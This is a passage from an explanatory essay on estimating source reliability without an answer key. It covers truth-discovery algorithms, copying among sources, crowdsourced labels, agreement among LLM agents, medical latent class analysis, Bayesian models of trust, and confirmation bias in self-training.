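| Investment | 75.4 | 94.5 | 76.4 | 92.4 |
| 2-Estimates | 75.4 | 87.0 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| 3-Estimates | 70.8 | 87.0 | 90.5 | 91.0 |
| Accuracy weights only | 86.8 | 91.0 | 89.9 | 91.0 |
| Accuracy weights and copy detection | 94.3 | 96.0 | 89.2 | 95.8 |

On the flight data, 11 of the 15 methods did worse than majority voting when they estimated source reliability themselves, but all 15 did better when given measured reliabilities. The failures therefore came from the reliability estimates, not from how the methods combined answers. The measured reliabilities had an advantage because they came from the same gold standard that graded the answers, but this is unlikely to explain TruthFinder's 16-point gap.

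Copying made the estimates wrong. Li and colleagues found five groups of flight sites that shared data. The largest group had five sites with an average accuracy of 71%, and the next had four sites averaging 53%. Keeping only one site from each group raised the accuracy of majority voting from 86.4% to 92.7%, higher than every iterative method except the one with copy detection. The other iterative methods tended to give the copiers higher scores.

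Copying did much less harm on stocks, where the largest group was 11 sites that all took their data from one company and were right 92% of the time. Removing copiers raised majority voting's accuracy only from 90.8% to 92.3%. Five of the 15 loops beat majority voting, and the best reached 93.0%. Copy detection made the results worse because it counted nearly right values as false, and so wrongly flagged good sites with similar numbers as copiers.

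The results over a whole month were similar. On flights, the method with copy detection averaged 98.7%, compared with 88.7% for majority voting and 63.9% for 2-Estimates. On stocks, it averaged 88.4%, compared with 92.2% for majority voting. Without the gold standard, a user would not know which kind of data they had, or therefore whether to turn copy detection on.

In the flight data, the number of sites giving a value was also a poor guide to whether it was correct. When 50% to 60% of the sites gave the most common value, it was right only half the time. Li and colleagues examined 20 of the best method's errors in this data. Accurate reliability estimates would have fixed ten of them, and knowing which sites copied from others would have fixed two more. In seven of the other eight, more than half of the sites gave the same wrong value.

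More sources did not always help either. Li and colleagues added sites one at a time, starting with those that supplied the most correct values. For most methods, results peaked after five stock sites or nine flight sites and then got worse. The best stock site, which can only be identified with an answer key, supplied the right value for 93% of the items on its own, as many as the best loop did with all 55 sites.

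### Thousands of simulated datasets

Waguih and Berti-Équille argue that gold standards are too small for a systematic comparison, because they generally cover less than 10% of the data. They generated 9,120 datasets, each with 50 sources and 1,000 items, and compared majority voting with 12 algorithms. Their main measure was precision, the share of accepted values that are true.

When most sources were right most of the time, almost every method had a precision close to 100%, so the loop had few errors to correct. When the simulation spread the true claims among the sources at random, all the methods were within two points of each other.

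The hardest cases had 40 sources that were always wrong and ten that were always right. In these cases, the number of different answers to each item made a large difference. If there are only two possible answers, the 40 wrong sources all agree and outvote the ten right ones. If there are 11, the wrong sources spread over ten false answers, with about four behind each, so the ten right sources form the largest group. Waguih and Berti-Équille also found that most methods did worse than random guessing when items had few different answers, and improved as the number of answers grew.

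When the sources ranged from one that was always wrong to one that was always right, the precision of every method stayed close to zero, even when each source answered more items. Waguih and Berti-Équille consider this bad news because they expect the reliability of websites to vary in a similar way.

These simulations did not include copying, so they cannot show the problem that Li and colleagues found on flights. Waguih and Berti-Équille also tested the methods on five real datasets. The next table gives the precision of majority voting and two loops that make no attempt to detect copying:

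| Data | Majority vote | TruthFinder | Accuracy weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of books | 98.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| Flights | 82.1 | 79.7 | 79.2 |
| Weather | 63.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| City populations | 82.1 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| Biographies | 70.7 | 70.6 | 70.5 |

The loops gained about three points on city populations, lost about three on flights, and made little difference elsewhere. Adding copy detection to the accuracy weights raised precision from 79.2% to 91.1% on flights, but lowered it from 64.4% to 52.3% on weather, where honest sites report similar values because they describe the same conditions.

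On average, the best method for each dataset beat majority voting by 3.2 points. After accounting for running time, Waguih and Berti-Équille concluded that none of the algorithms had a clear benefit. On flights, accuracy weights with copy detection took about 120 times as long as majority voting.

The weather results show how a gold standard can be doubtful. The one used here came from a single website, AccuWeather, and covered 74% of the items, far more than usual. Waguih and Berti-Équille simulated datasets of the same shape and got similar precision only when 35% of the claims were true. Either most claims on weather sites are wrong, or AccuWeather is a poor gold standard. Waguih and Berti-Équille took the result as a reason to doubt AccuWeather's authority.

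Published comparisons can also make the loop look more accurate than it would be in practice, because researchers use the truth to choose its settings. Waguih and Berti-Équille chose each algorithm's settings to do well on the book data. Changing one setting of 3-Estimates from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered its precision on those data from 99% to 66%, while majority voting, which has no settings, reached 98%. The best settings for books were not the best for the other datasets, and someone without an answer key cannot tell which settings to use.

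### When the majority is usually wrong

Majority voting is sometimes a weak baseline. *Truth Discovery to Resolve Object Conflicts in Linked Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2015) studied facts that many organisations and individuals publish on the web in a shared format. On its six datasets, majority voting was right only 30% to 45% of the time.

About half of the disputed facts had no leading answer. Each fact had 11 conflicting values on average, and many of them differed only in form. For example, one source gives the opening date of the Statue of Liberty as "1886-10-28" and another as "28 October 1886". A vote that compares text literally counts these as different answers. Liu and colleagues attribute 43% of the conflicts to differences in presentation or precision and 12% to plain errors.

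The loop gives most sources in these data unreliable scores because each supplies only one to ten of the conflicting values. Liu and colleagues average each source's score from the loop with an initial estimate of its quality, based on the links between sources. Their method was more accurate than both majority voting and TruthFinder, partly because the links provide evidence from outside the disputed answers.

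### Crowdsourced labels

Crowdsourcing is kinder to the loop, because workers usually answer separately and have less chance to copy each other. Here are the percentages of right answers on four public datasets:

| Task | Answers per item | Majority vote | EM with one reliability per worker | Dawid and Skene's full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two listings describe the same product? | 3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
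| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| How relevant is a document to a topic? | 4.9 | 54.2 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| How adult is a website's content? | 8.4 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |

Dawid and Skene's full method did at least as well as majority voting on all four. Its advantage comes from the confusion matrix. In the product task, workers easily notice when two products differ but often fail to recognise a match. A single reliability score for each worker averages over these two skills.

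Accuracy understates the gain on that task because 88% of the pairs are different products, so always answering "different" would be 88% accurate. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false matches, is 59% for majority voting, 64% for EM with one reliability per worker, and 72% for the full method.

On the same answers in the document task, EM with one reliability per worker was six points less accurate than majority voting, and the full method was seven points more accurate. The loop can therefore help or harm, and nobody could have told from the agreement scores alone which method was more accurate.

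Weighting did not help with numerical answers in another public dataset, where workers scored the emotion in 700 texts from −100 to 100. The unweighted mean of their scores missed the true value by 12.0 points on average, while three methods that weight workers by estimated quality missed by 12.2, 13.9 and 16.4 points.

Better initial reliability estimates raise accuracy substantially in some cases. In a simulation on the document task, basing each worker's initial reliability on 20 items with known answers, instead of on a majority vote, raised the accuracy of EM with one reliability per worker from 48.2% to 55.2%. It raised the full method's accuracy by only 0.1 points. On the tweets, where workers took a real 20-item test, the effect on either method was 0.1 points or less. Each tweet had 20 answers, so the loop could already estimate the workers' reliability well.

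A tie with majority voting does not mean that the loop has failed, because majority voting sometimes already produces the best possible labels. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) gives conditions under which this happens. For example, a plain majority vote is the best rule for Shapley and Grofman's group with reliabilities of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70.

### Three votes per item are too few for simple agreement scores

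*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates 12 workers answering 1,500 yes/no items. Five are experts, with reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.97, five are mediocre, at 0.58 to 0.72, and two are worse than guessing, at 0.35 to 0.50. Each item gets three, five or seven answers.

Dawid and Skene's method was six to seven points more accurate than majority voting and four to seven points more accurate than weighting workers by their agreement with the consensus. With three answers per item, even the two bad workers ended up near the maximum weight. Each answer made up a third of the vote used to score it, and the consensus was wrong on about a fifth of the items. Nearly all workers had similar weights, so the weighted vote gave almost the same results as majority voting.

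Even without the bad workers, Dawid and Skene's method was 3.0 to 3.5 points ahead of majority voting. It was 8.7 to 10.8 points ahead when workers missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms, a pattern that a confusion matrix can describe. But the simulated workers made their mistakes independently, so the simulation gives no evidence about workers who share errors.

### How much confidence to place in the answers

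Many users need to know how likely an answer is to be right. A method is well calibrated if the answers it gives 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* compares confidence with accuracy on 39 human-labelled datasets. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points for majority voting and 13.6 for Dawid and Skene's method.

The two methods err in opposite directions. Majority voting is underconfident if we read the share of votes as its confidence. Suppose five independent workers, each with a reliability of 0.8, split four to one on a yes/no item. The majority has 80% of the votes, but the odds that it is right are 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

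Dawid and Skene's method is overconfident, and both inflated reliability estimates and copied answers can cause this. If three workers with estimated reliabilities of 0.9 agree, the method gives odds of 729 to 1 that they are right. If their real reliability is 0.8 and two of them copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1. A user who trusts the method's confidence may therefore not check the answers that most need checking.

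Which method has the smaller gap can depend on the sources. One of the 39 datasets has 800 pairs of sentences, and the task is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. With ten human judgments per pair, the gap was 16.9 points for majority voting and 6.8 for Dawid and Skene's method. When language models labelled the same pairs, the gap was 1.5 points for majority voting and 8.9 for Dawid and Skene's method.

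### Thirteen language models and one exam

In the newest comparison, the sources that share errors are also the least accurate. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, gave 13 AI agents 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Six of the agents used the same language model, Llama 3.2, with different instructions or tools, and answered 43% to 49% of the questions correctly. Four used versions of Qwen 2.5 and scored 76% to 83%. The remaining three used other models and scored 61% to 63%.

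| Method | Accuracy on 160 questions |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% |
| Sums | 61.9% |
| TruthFinder | 52.5% |
| A loop with one reliability per agent | 51.3% |
| Investment | 50.6% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 50.0% |

The loop with one reliability per agent stopped after 18 rounds on average, with accuracy 11 points below the majority vote it started from. The six Llama agents often agreed with each other, so their estimated reliability rose. Dawid and Skene's method gave the most common answer among these six on 98.8% of the questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time.

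The reliability scores also tended to rank the agents in reverse order of their true accuracy. The rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy was −0.62 for Dawid and Skene's method, where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 is a fully reversed one. Counting how often each agent agreed with the others gave −0.58, so the ranking was wrong even without the feedback loop. This happened even though the 13 agents were right about 60% of the time on average.

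More questions did not solve the problem. On 10,000 MMLU questions, majority voting got 67.4% right and the loop with one reliability per agent got 63.3%. On TruthfulQA, a test whose wrong options are popular misconceptions, majority voting got 65.0% and the loop got 56.6%. On an easy science test where almost every agent was right, both got 96.9%.

To check whether the methods themselves were faulty, Berti-Equille ran the same code on 13 simulated agents that made independent errors and had accuracies from 30% to 92%. On 160 questions, Dawid and Skene's method got 99.2% right and majority voting got 97.8%. This comparison isolates the cause better than the real datasets can, because only the sources changed.

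Reducing the weight of agents that share a language model, so that together they count as about one vote, raised accuracy on the 160 questions to 71.6%. Berti-Equille then tried the same correction on many smaller groups of agents. It beat majority voting on MMLU in 98% of the random groups in which the largest set of related agents was not the most accurate, but lost in 84% of those in which it was.

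Copies can help if the original is good. Berti-Equille added ten imperfect copies of the best agent to the 13. Majority voting rose from 61.2% to 80.8%, and the loop without any correction reached 82.5%. The corrected method stayed at 71% to 72% because it treated the copies as one group. Berti-Equille also tested whether two statistics that need no true answers could distinguish helpful groups from harmful ones. Across all four tests together, both were barely better than chance.

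### Medical tests that miss the same patients

Shared errors can distort medical results even when the model fits the data perfectly. Medical researchers often use latent class analysis, which belongs to the same family as Dawid and Skene's method. It assumes two hidden groups, ill and healthy, and estimates each test's error rates from the pattern of results. The usual version, like Hui and Walter's method, also assumes that the tests make independent errors within each group.

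Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have a disease, 100 at an early stage and 100 at a late stage. Three older tests detect a substance that appears only at the late stage. Each test finds 90 of the 100 late-stage patients, misses the rest independently of the other tests, and gives no false alarms. Each test's true sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, is 45%.

The early-stage patients look exactly like healthy people on all three tests. Latent class analysis will therefore estimate that 100 people are ill, which is half the true number, and that each test has a sensitivity of 90%, which is twice the true value. The model fits perfectly because its only error is in how it labels the two hidden groups, which are late-stage patients and everyone else rather than ill and healthy people.

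Now add a better test that detects 95% of patients at both stages and also gives no false alarms. It finds 95 early-stage patients whom the older tests miss, and the model counts all 95 as false alarms:

| | Estimated share of people diagnosed correctly | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Each older test | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Better test | 90.0% | 99.0% |

A fourth test can reveal that a model is wrong, but a two-group model still fits these data perfectly, so checking its fit would not reveal a problem.

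Definitive diagnoses do help if doctors make them for the right people. If doctors investigated only those who were positive on the older tests, they would find that all of them were ill, and the estimates would look sound. They would discover the mistake by investigating the 95 people who were positive only on the better test, but a hospital that believed the model would be least likely to investigate those people.

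### Community Notes

The social media platform X uses agreement scoring on questions that mostly have no answer key. In its Community Notes programme, users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. X scores raters partly by whether their ratings match each note's final status. It calculates in two rounds so that the first round's scores can affect the second. A note also needs support from raters who usually disagree with each other.

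The last requirement makes it harder for a group with a shared leaning to get a note approved on its own, but such a group can still block one. If raters on one side reject a correct note, it lacks the support it needs from both sides, and the raters who backed it gain nothing for being right.

Agreement between opposing groups is better evidence than agreement within one group, but both groups can share a false belief. X could then approve a misleading note and lower the standing of the raters who objected. The note's final status can't be used to detect this error, because X judges raters by that same status. Measuring how often it happens requires an outside standard, such as professional fact-checks, which cover only some of the posts that attract notes.

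## Do people who judge sources by their own beliefs fall into the same loop?

One person can fall into a similar loop alone. Someone who can't check a claim may compare it with what they already believe, and trust the speaker more or less depending on the match. Their own belief takes the place of the combined answer. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, compare this strategy, called expectation-based updating, with outcome-based updating, where people score a source against results they later learn. Pregnancy tests suit outcome-based updating because everyone eventually finds out whether the test was right.

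Judging sources by one's own beliefs can be reasonable. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) imagine a reader who thinks vaccines don't cause autism and sees an acquaintance claim that they do. It seems reasonable for the reader to trust the acquaintance a little less, and also to take the claim a little more seriously, but doing both at once causes difficulty.

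### One report changes both belief and trust

Bovens and Hartmann proposed a model of this in 2003. In its basic form, a source either always tells the truth or answers at random. The listener doesn't know which, and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, to update their belief in the claim and their trust in the source together.

Suppose the listener thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true and gives the source a 50% chance of being reliable. There are four possible situations:

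| Situation | Before any report | After a report for the claim | After a report against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, source reliable | 35% | 58.3% | 0% |
| Claim true, source flips a coin | 35% | 29.2% | 43.8% |
| Claim false, source reliable | 15% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Claim false, source flips a coin | 15% | 12.5% | 18.8% |

Each entry in the second column of results is the starting probability multiplied by the chance of a favourable report in that situation (1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 in turn), then divided by the sum of the four products, 0.6. Adding the first two rows gives the new belief in the claim, and adding the first and third gives the new trust in the source.

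A report for the claim raises the listener's belief in it from 70% to 87.5% and trust in the source from 50% to 58.3%. A report against it lowers belief to 43.8% and trust to 37.5%. Trust changes in both cases even though the listener never learns whether the claim is true.

### Using the same report twice

The calculation above uses each report once. A listener who instead revises the belief first and then judges the source by the revised belief uses the report twice. After the report against the claim, the listener thinks the claim is 56% likely to be false, up from 30%. Given that new belief, the report seems fairly plausible, so trust in the source rises to 53%. The report has served as evidence for itself, just as X's wrong vote in the failing run helped choose the answer that then raised X's score.

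The shortcut can also run in the other order. Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, describe a mistake they call pre-screening. People first use an expert's statements to decide how credible the expert is, and then use the same statements again, weighted by that credibility, to decide what is true. The three methods give these results:

| | Exact update | Belief first, then trust | Trust first, then belief (pre-screening) |
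|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after a report for | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| Trust after a report for | 58% | 64% | 58% |
| Belief after a report against | 44% | 44% | 51% |
| Trust after a report against | 38% | 53% | 38% |

In this example, the pre-screener accepts welcome news too readily and unwelcome news too slowly, which looks like confirmation bias even though the pre-screener has no wish to be proved right. Hsiaw and Cheng find that pre-screening alone can produce confirmation bias, overconfidence and the opposites of both. Two people with the same starting beliefs and the same information can disagree because they met the experts in a different order. First impressions of an expert's credibility last a long time, and Hsiaw and Cheng find that too little trust is hard to undo.

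### Forgetting how belief and trust are connected

Errors also build up when one source makes several reports. After one favourable report, the table rules out the combination of a reliable source and a false claim. A listener may remember only the two totals, 87.5% for the claim and 58.3% for the source. Treating these as independent gives the ruled-out combination a 7% probability, and the next favourable report rules it out again. After five favourable reports, the exact update leaves a 1 in 78 chance that the claim is false, while treating the totals as independent after each report leaves about 1 in 32,000.

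If the source instead makes one report for the claim and one against it, the exact update shows that the source is flipping a coin, and belief returns to 70%. The shortcut leaves belief at 65% if the favourable report came first and at 63% if it came second. It also leaves 26% or 34% trust in a source that has contradicted itself.

For one claim and one source, the exact method only requires keeping the four-row table. But the table doubles in size with every extra claim or source, and Merdes and colleagues think people can hardly avoid updating step by step.

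### When the listener starts to distrust a truthful source

Olsson's 2011 model allows any reliability from 0 to 1, including sources that are usually wrong. The listener spreads probability over all these values. If m is the average of that spread and P is the current belief in the claim, a favourable report has two effects:

1. The odds that the claim is true are multiplied by m / (1 − m).
2. The probability of each possible reliability x is multiplied by x × P + (1 − x) × (1 − P), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

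Researchers usually apply these steps to one report at a time, which is also a shortcut. A favourable report raises trust when P is above one half and lowers it when P is below one half. Once m falls below one half, the listener treats the source's statements as evidence for the opposite.

Judging a source by one's own beliefs can turn a listener against a source that is always right. Suppose a listener thinks a true claim is only 5% likely, and the listener's initial trust in the source follows the distribution used in Merdes and colleagues' simulations, which averages two-thirds. The first correct report raises belief in the claim to 9.5% but lowers trust to 52%. The second raises belief to 10.4% and lowers trust to 43%. The third lowers belief to 8.1%, because the listener now expects the source to be wrong more often than right. Every further correct report lowers both belief and trust.

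An exact update with the same starting spread does better. After n reports that all support the claim, it has multiplied the original odds by n + 1, so belief reaches 50% after 18 reports.

### The exact update can also settle on a falsehood

If the claim is false and the source always asserts it, the exact update moves from even odds to 11 to 1 in favour of the false claim after ten reports, and to 101 to 1 after a hundred, even though it counts nothing twice. A truthful source talking about a true claim and a liar talking about a false one produce the same reports, so the listener's initial trust determines which explanation the listener favours. The same mirror-image problem prevents anyone from telling a crowd that is always right from one that is always wrong.

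The shortcut raises the odds faster, to 107 to 1 after five reports, compared with 6 to 1 for the exact update. Using the evidence only once therefore reduces overconfidence, but the listener still can't tell which sources deserve trust.

If the same listener had instead scored the liar on ten earlier claims whose answers later became known, average trust would have fallen from 67% to 15%, and the listener would then take the liar's next statement as evidence for the opposite. This method assumes that the outcomes are known for certain, which von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, point out is hard to justify in the strictest sense.

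### What the simulations found

Hahn and colleagues tested Olsson's model by simulating listeners who each received ten reports on one claim from one source. They varied both the source's true reliability and the share of claims that are true from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran every combination 1,000 times. For comparison, they included listeners who kept their trust fixed at 0.66 and listeners who knew the source's true reliability. Merdes and colleagues later added a step-by-step version of Bovens and Hartmann's model.

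When listeners began with no view on the claim, both models that update trust were about as accurate as fixed trust, and von Sydow and colleagues report that Olsson's model did slightly worse when the source was right more than half the time. None of these listeners coped with a source that was usually wrong. Olsson's model can represent such a source, but a listener who starts out mildly trusting can judge it only by the consistency of its reports, so a source that is consistently wrong seems dependable.

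Listeners judged sources more accurately when they knew how often claims of that kind are true. If 95% of them are true, a source that keeps denying them is probably unreliable. In Olsson's model, when claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, listeners' trust in a source came close to its real reliability. When sources were wrong more often than right, listeners in the model also formed more accurate beliefs than listeners whose trust was fixed.

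But with a good source and very common or very rare claims, the extra knowledge made Olsson's listeners do worse than they had without it, and worse than listeners with fixed trust. They relied so heavily on their expectations that they almost ignored the reports, as in the example of the 5% claim. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model gives an effective way to work out a source's reliability without a record of its past accuracy.

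Von Sydow and colleagues followed groups of 50 listeners for 50 steps. All the claims were true, and some listeners could talk to their neighbours while others received only their own evidence. When sources were right 66% of the time, the listeners who talked and updated their trust moved towards the truth fastest. Listeners who talked but kept their trust fixed later overtook them. In some runs, the trust-updating groups split into opposing camps that took each other's statements as evidence for the opposite, and they stayed split.

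When sources were right 90% of the time, the groups did not split, and updating trust helped them reach the truth sooner. Judging sources by one's own beliefs therefore worked best when the evidence was already good. Von Sydow and colleagues write that they could not fully agree on how to interpret the early gains.

### A small bias in the listener's own judgement

Even a reader with unlimited evidence and correct arithmetic can end up trusting the wrong sources. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) model readers who face a new question each period, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election, and never learn the answer. They judge a news source by how closely its reports match their own reasoning over many questions, and they assume that this reasoning is noisy but unbiased.

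In the simplest version, readers know how accurate their own reasoning is but not which answer suits which political side. Gentzkow and colleagues measure accuracy as the correlation with the truth, and bias as the correlation with one side's position after removing any link between that position and the truth. If the reader has accuracy a and bias b, and the source has accuracy α and bias β, the correlation between them is

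a × α + b × β.

The reader believes that b is zero, so divides this correlation by a to estimate the source's accuracy. The estimate is α + (b/a) × β. What matters is the size of the reader's bias compared with the reader's accuracy, and if both are small, the error can still be large. Here are the results for a reader with an accuracy of 0.1:

| Source | True accuracy | Bias | Trust if the reader is unbiased | Trust if the reader's bias is 0.05 |
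|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Like-minded | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Opposite-minded | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Like-minded and uninformative | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The slightly biased reader prefers the like-minded source to the more accurate neutral one, and partly trusts a source that contains no information about the truth. More questions don't help, because the measured correlation settles at the value that misleads the reader.

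The bias does harm when readers use their own weak reasoning to judge stronger evidence. Without any sources, it would do little harm, because a reader who knows their reasoning is weak would not rely on it much. Noise alone doesn't cause the problem, since an unbiased reader with equally noisy reasoning learns the true accuracy of every source.

Gentzkow and colleagues find that reading a wide range of sources may reduce divisions between readers, leave them unchanged or make them worse. Readers who know which side each answer favours can come to believe that their own side is closer to the truth on average. But if everyone reads the same unbiased source, disagreement usually stays small even among biased readers. These mathematical results about idealised readers show that a small bias could be enough to cause lasting distrust, but not how much real distrust it explains.

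### Do people reason this way?

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 people to rate a source's reliability from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim by that source. In one scenario, a nurse recommends either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough. Expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered them by about 1.1. When the team repeated the test with 79 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the gain was similar, but the loss was only 0.2 points and too uncertain to count as an effect.

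Trust also carried over to the next claim. In a third experiment, 416 people read one claim and then rated a different claim from the same source, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. The questions never mentioned reliability. People rated the second claim about 0.6 points higher when the first had been expected than when it was unexpected.

The participants did not know that the unexpected claims were false. They lowered a source's standing only because they found its claims less convincing. In other tests, a claim became less convincing when it came from an unreliable source, such as a drug addict recommending valium. This reaction divides the simulated groups into camps. However, the exact update and pre-screening both predict that expected claims raise trust and unexpected claims lower it. Revising the belief first can raise trust after a mildly unexpected claim, as in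 the example with the 70% belief, but it also lowers trust if the claim seems unlikely enough. The experiments show that people judge sources by their own beliefs, but not whether they also count the evidence twice.

People can adjust for shared errors if they know about them. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, had several sources support an unlikely claim one after another. Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts that trust should first fall and then recover as independent sources confirm each other. If belief in the claim starts at 30% and trust in each source at 50%, trust in the first source falls to 38% after one report, then rises to 53% after two and 61% after three.

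Participants' trust followed the same U-shape. It fell again when they learned that the sources shared a background, such as having attended the same poor school, as the model also predicts. They adjusted in the right direction even when a shared background was only possible. But the experimenters had told them about the schools. A listener who hears only three matching reports has no reason to make that correction and would keep trusting all three sources.

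## Is self-training in machine learning the same loop?

A single model can also learn from its own answers. Machine-learning researchers call this self-training, and they use it when people have labelled only a few examples but many unlabelled ones are available. It usually works like this:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
2. Use the model to label the other items. These labels are pseudo-labels, meaning that the model's own output serves as the correct answer in further training.
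3. Train the model on the labelled examples and the pseudo-labels together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new model.

The pseudo-labels take the place of the combined answer. If a pseudo-label is wrong, step 3 trains the model to repeat the mistake, and the model then produces the next set of pseudo-labels.

Self-training dates back to at least the 1960s. *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown pattern from its own output instead of from a teacher. It showed that the machine never quite becomes the best possible detector, but performs almost as well in practice. *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) used self-training to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applied it to deep neural networks, which *A Review of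 Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) describes as its first use in deep learning for images. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, training on pseudo-labels, the network's own predictions, cut the error rate from 21.9% to 16.2%. Lee gave pseudo-labels no weight at first and increased their weight slowly, because early ones are often wrong.

Yarowsky's results show how much the starting labels matter. The word "plant" appeared 7,538 times in the text, meaning either a living thing or a factory. The program first labelled only the 188 uses that appeared with "life" or "manufacturing", then learned other clues from them and labelled more uses in each round. Over 12 words, Yarowsky's best version was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for a program trained on hand-labelled text. But for "sake", starting from one clue word per meaning gave only 59.6% accuracy, well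 below the 82.8% from always choosing the more common meaning. Starting from words in dictionary definitions gave 95.8%. Yarowsky warned that a strong clue can become "entrenched" for the wrong meaning.

### Confirmation bias

This failure is usually called confirmation bias, a term borrowed from psychology. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, describe a model that acts as both teacher and student. If its own labels get too much weight in training, it can't learn anything new. They improved the teacher by averaging the model's internal settings over many training steps. With 250 labelled photos of house numbers, this method had an error rate of 4.4%, compared with 27.8% for training on the labelled photos alone.

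Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the problem on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of ten kinds of object. They trained a network on batches of 100 photos. When only 500 photos in the set had labels, a batch contained about one labelled photo on average, so the pseudo-labels dominated training. Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to put at least 16 labelled photos in every batch. The other, mixup, trains the network on blends of two photos with their labels blended in the same proportions, which makes its predictions less confident.

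| Method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labelled photos per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

In a slightly different set-up, training on the labelled photos alone gave error rates of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Plain self-training therefore seems to have raised the error rate with 500 labels and lowered it with 4,000. The network also became more certain of its wrong answers as training went on. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) suggests that most of this damage may happen early in training, when pseudo-labels are least accurate.

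### How the two loops compare

| | Combining sources | Self-training |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The sources' reports | The items and the few true labels |
| What changes each round | The sources' weights | The model itself, and so its answers |
| Number of sources | Many | Usually one |
| What takes the place of the truth | The combined answer | The pseudo-labels |
| What can correct a mistake | Other sources with independent errors | Similar items that the model labels correctly |
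| Link to the truth | Usually none | The labelled examples |
| What lock-in looks like | The answers stop changing, and the favoured sources match them | The model reproduces its own labels, often with high confidence |

A lone model is always a dominant source. Its agreement with its own pseudo-labels is 100% before any retraining, so that score gives no information about its accuracy.

Reweighting can only choose among answers the sources have already given. If X is wrong on item 1, it stays wrong in every round. A model in self-training can learn a right answer it did not give before, but it can also lose one it had.

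Self-training has no second source to correct the first, but similar items can partly make up for this. If a model mislabels one photo of a cat but labels many similar photos correctly, retraining may correct the error, much as a majority vote would. This fails if the model makes the same mistake on all of them, just as voting fails when sources share errors.

The labelled examples also solve the mirror-image problem, in which reversing every answer fits the data equally well. Without labels, a model might separate cats from dogs, but the data would not determine which group to call cats.

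### A boundary that repairs itself and one that doesn't

A simple classifier can show both outcomes. Suppose each item is a number between 0 and 10, and the model labels items below a boundary as A and items above it as B. During retraining, each item should be at least one unit from the boundary, on the side that matches its pseudo-label, and any item that falls short adds a penalty equal to the missing distance. Retraining sets the boundary to minimize the total penalty, which is lowest where equal numbers of A and B items fall short.

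In the first case, there is a gap between the classes. True A items are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and true B items from 6 to 10, with 100 items per unit. The few labelled examples happen to put the boundary at 3.5, so the model wrongly labels the 50 items between 3.5 and 4 as B.

| | Boundary | Wrong pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.5 | 50 of 800 |
| After round 1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 5.0 | 0 |

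With the boundary at 3.5, there are 100 A-labelled items within one unit of it but only 50 B-labelled ones, because the gap begins at 4. The boundary therefore moves right until the two counts are equal, at 4.0. All the pseudo-labels are now correct, and the next round moves the boundary to the middle of the gap. Self-training corrects the boundary without any new labels because the true boundary lies in the gap.

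In the second case, the items are spread evenly from 0 to 10 with no gap, and the true class changes at 5. The boundary again starts at 3.5, but now 100 items lie within one unit on each side. The penalty is already as low as it can be, so the boundary never moves. The 150 items between 3.5 and 5 stay wrong in every round, and the model matches all of its own pseudo-labels. With ten times as many items, the boundary would still not move.

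Even with a gap, the boundary has to start close enough to it. If it starts at 3.2, it moves to 3.4, 3.8, 4.6 and then 5. If it starts at 3.0, it has 100 items on each side and stays there, because the gap is just too far away.

Without the rule that keeps items away from the boundary, a boundary at 3.5 would fit every pseudo-label perfectly, and training would not need to move it, whether or not the data had a gap. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) proves that this holds for linear classifiers in general. It also shows that a model may never change if it trains on its own probabilities instead of definite labels. If the model gives an item a 70% chance of being A, the training target is also 70%, so nothing needs to change.

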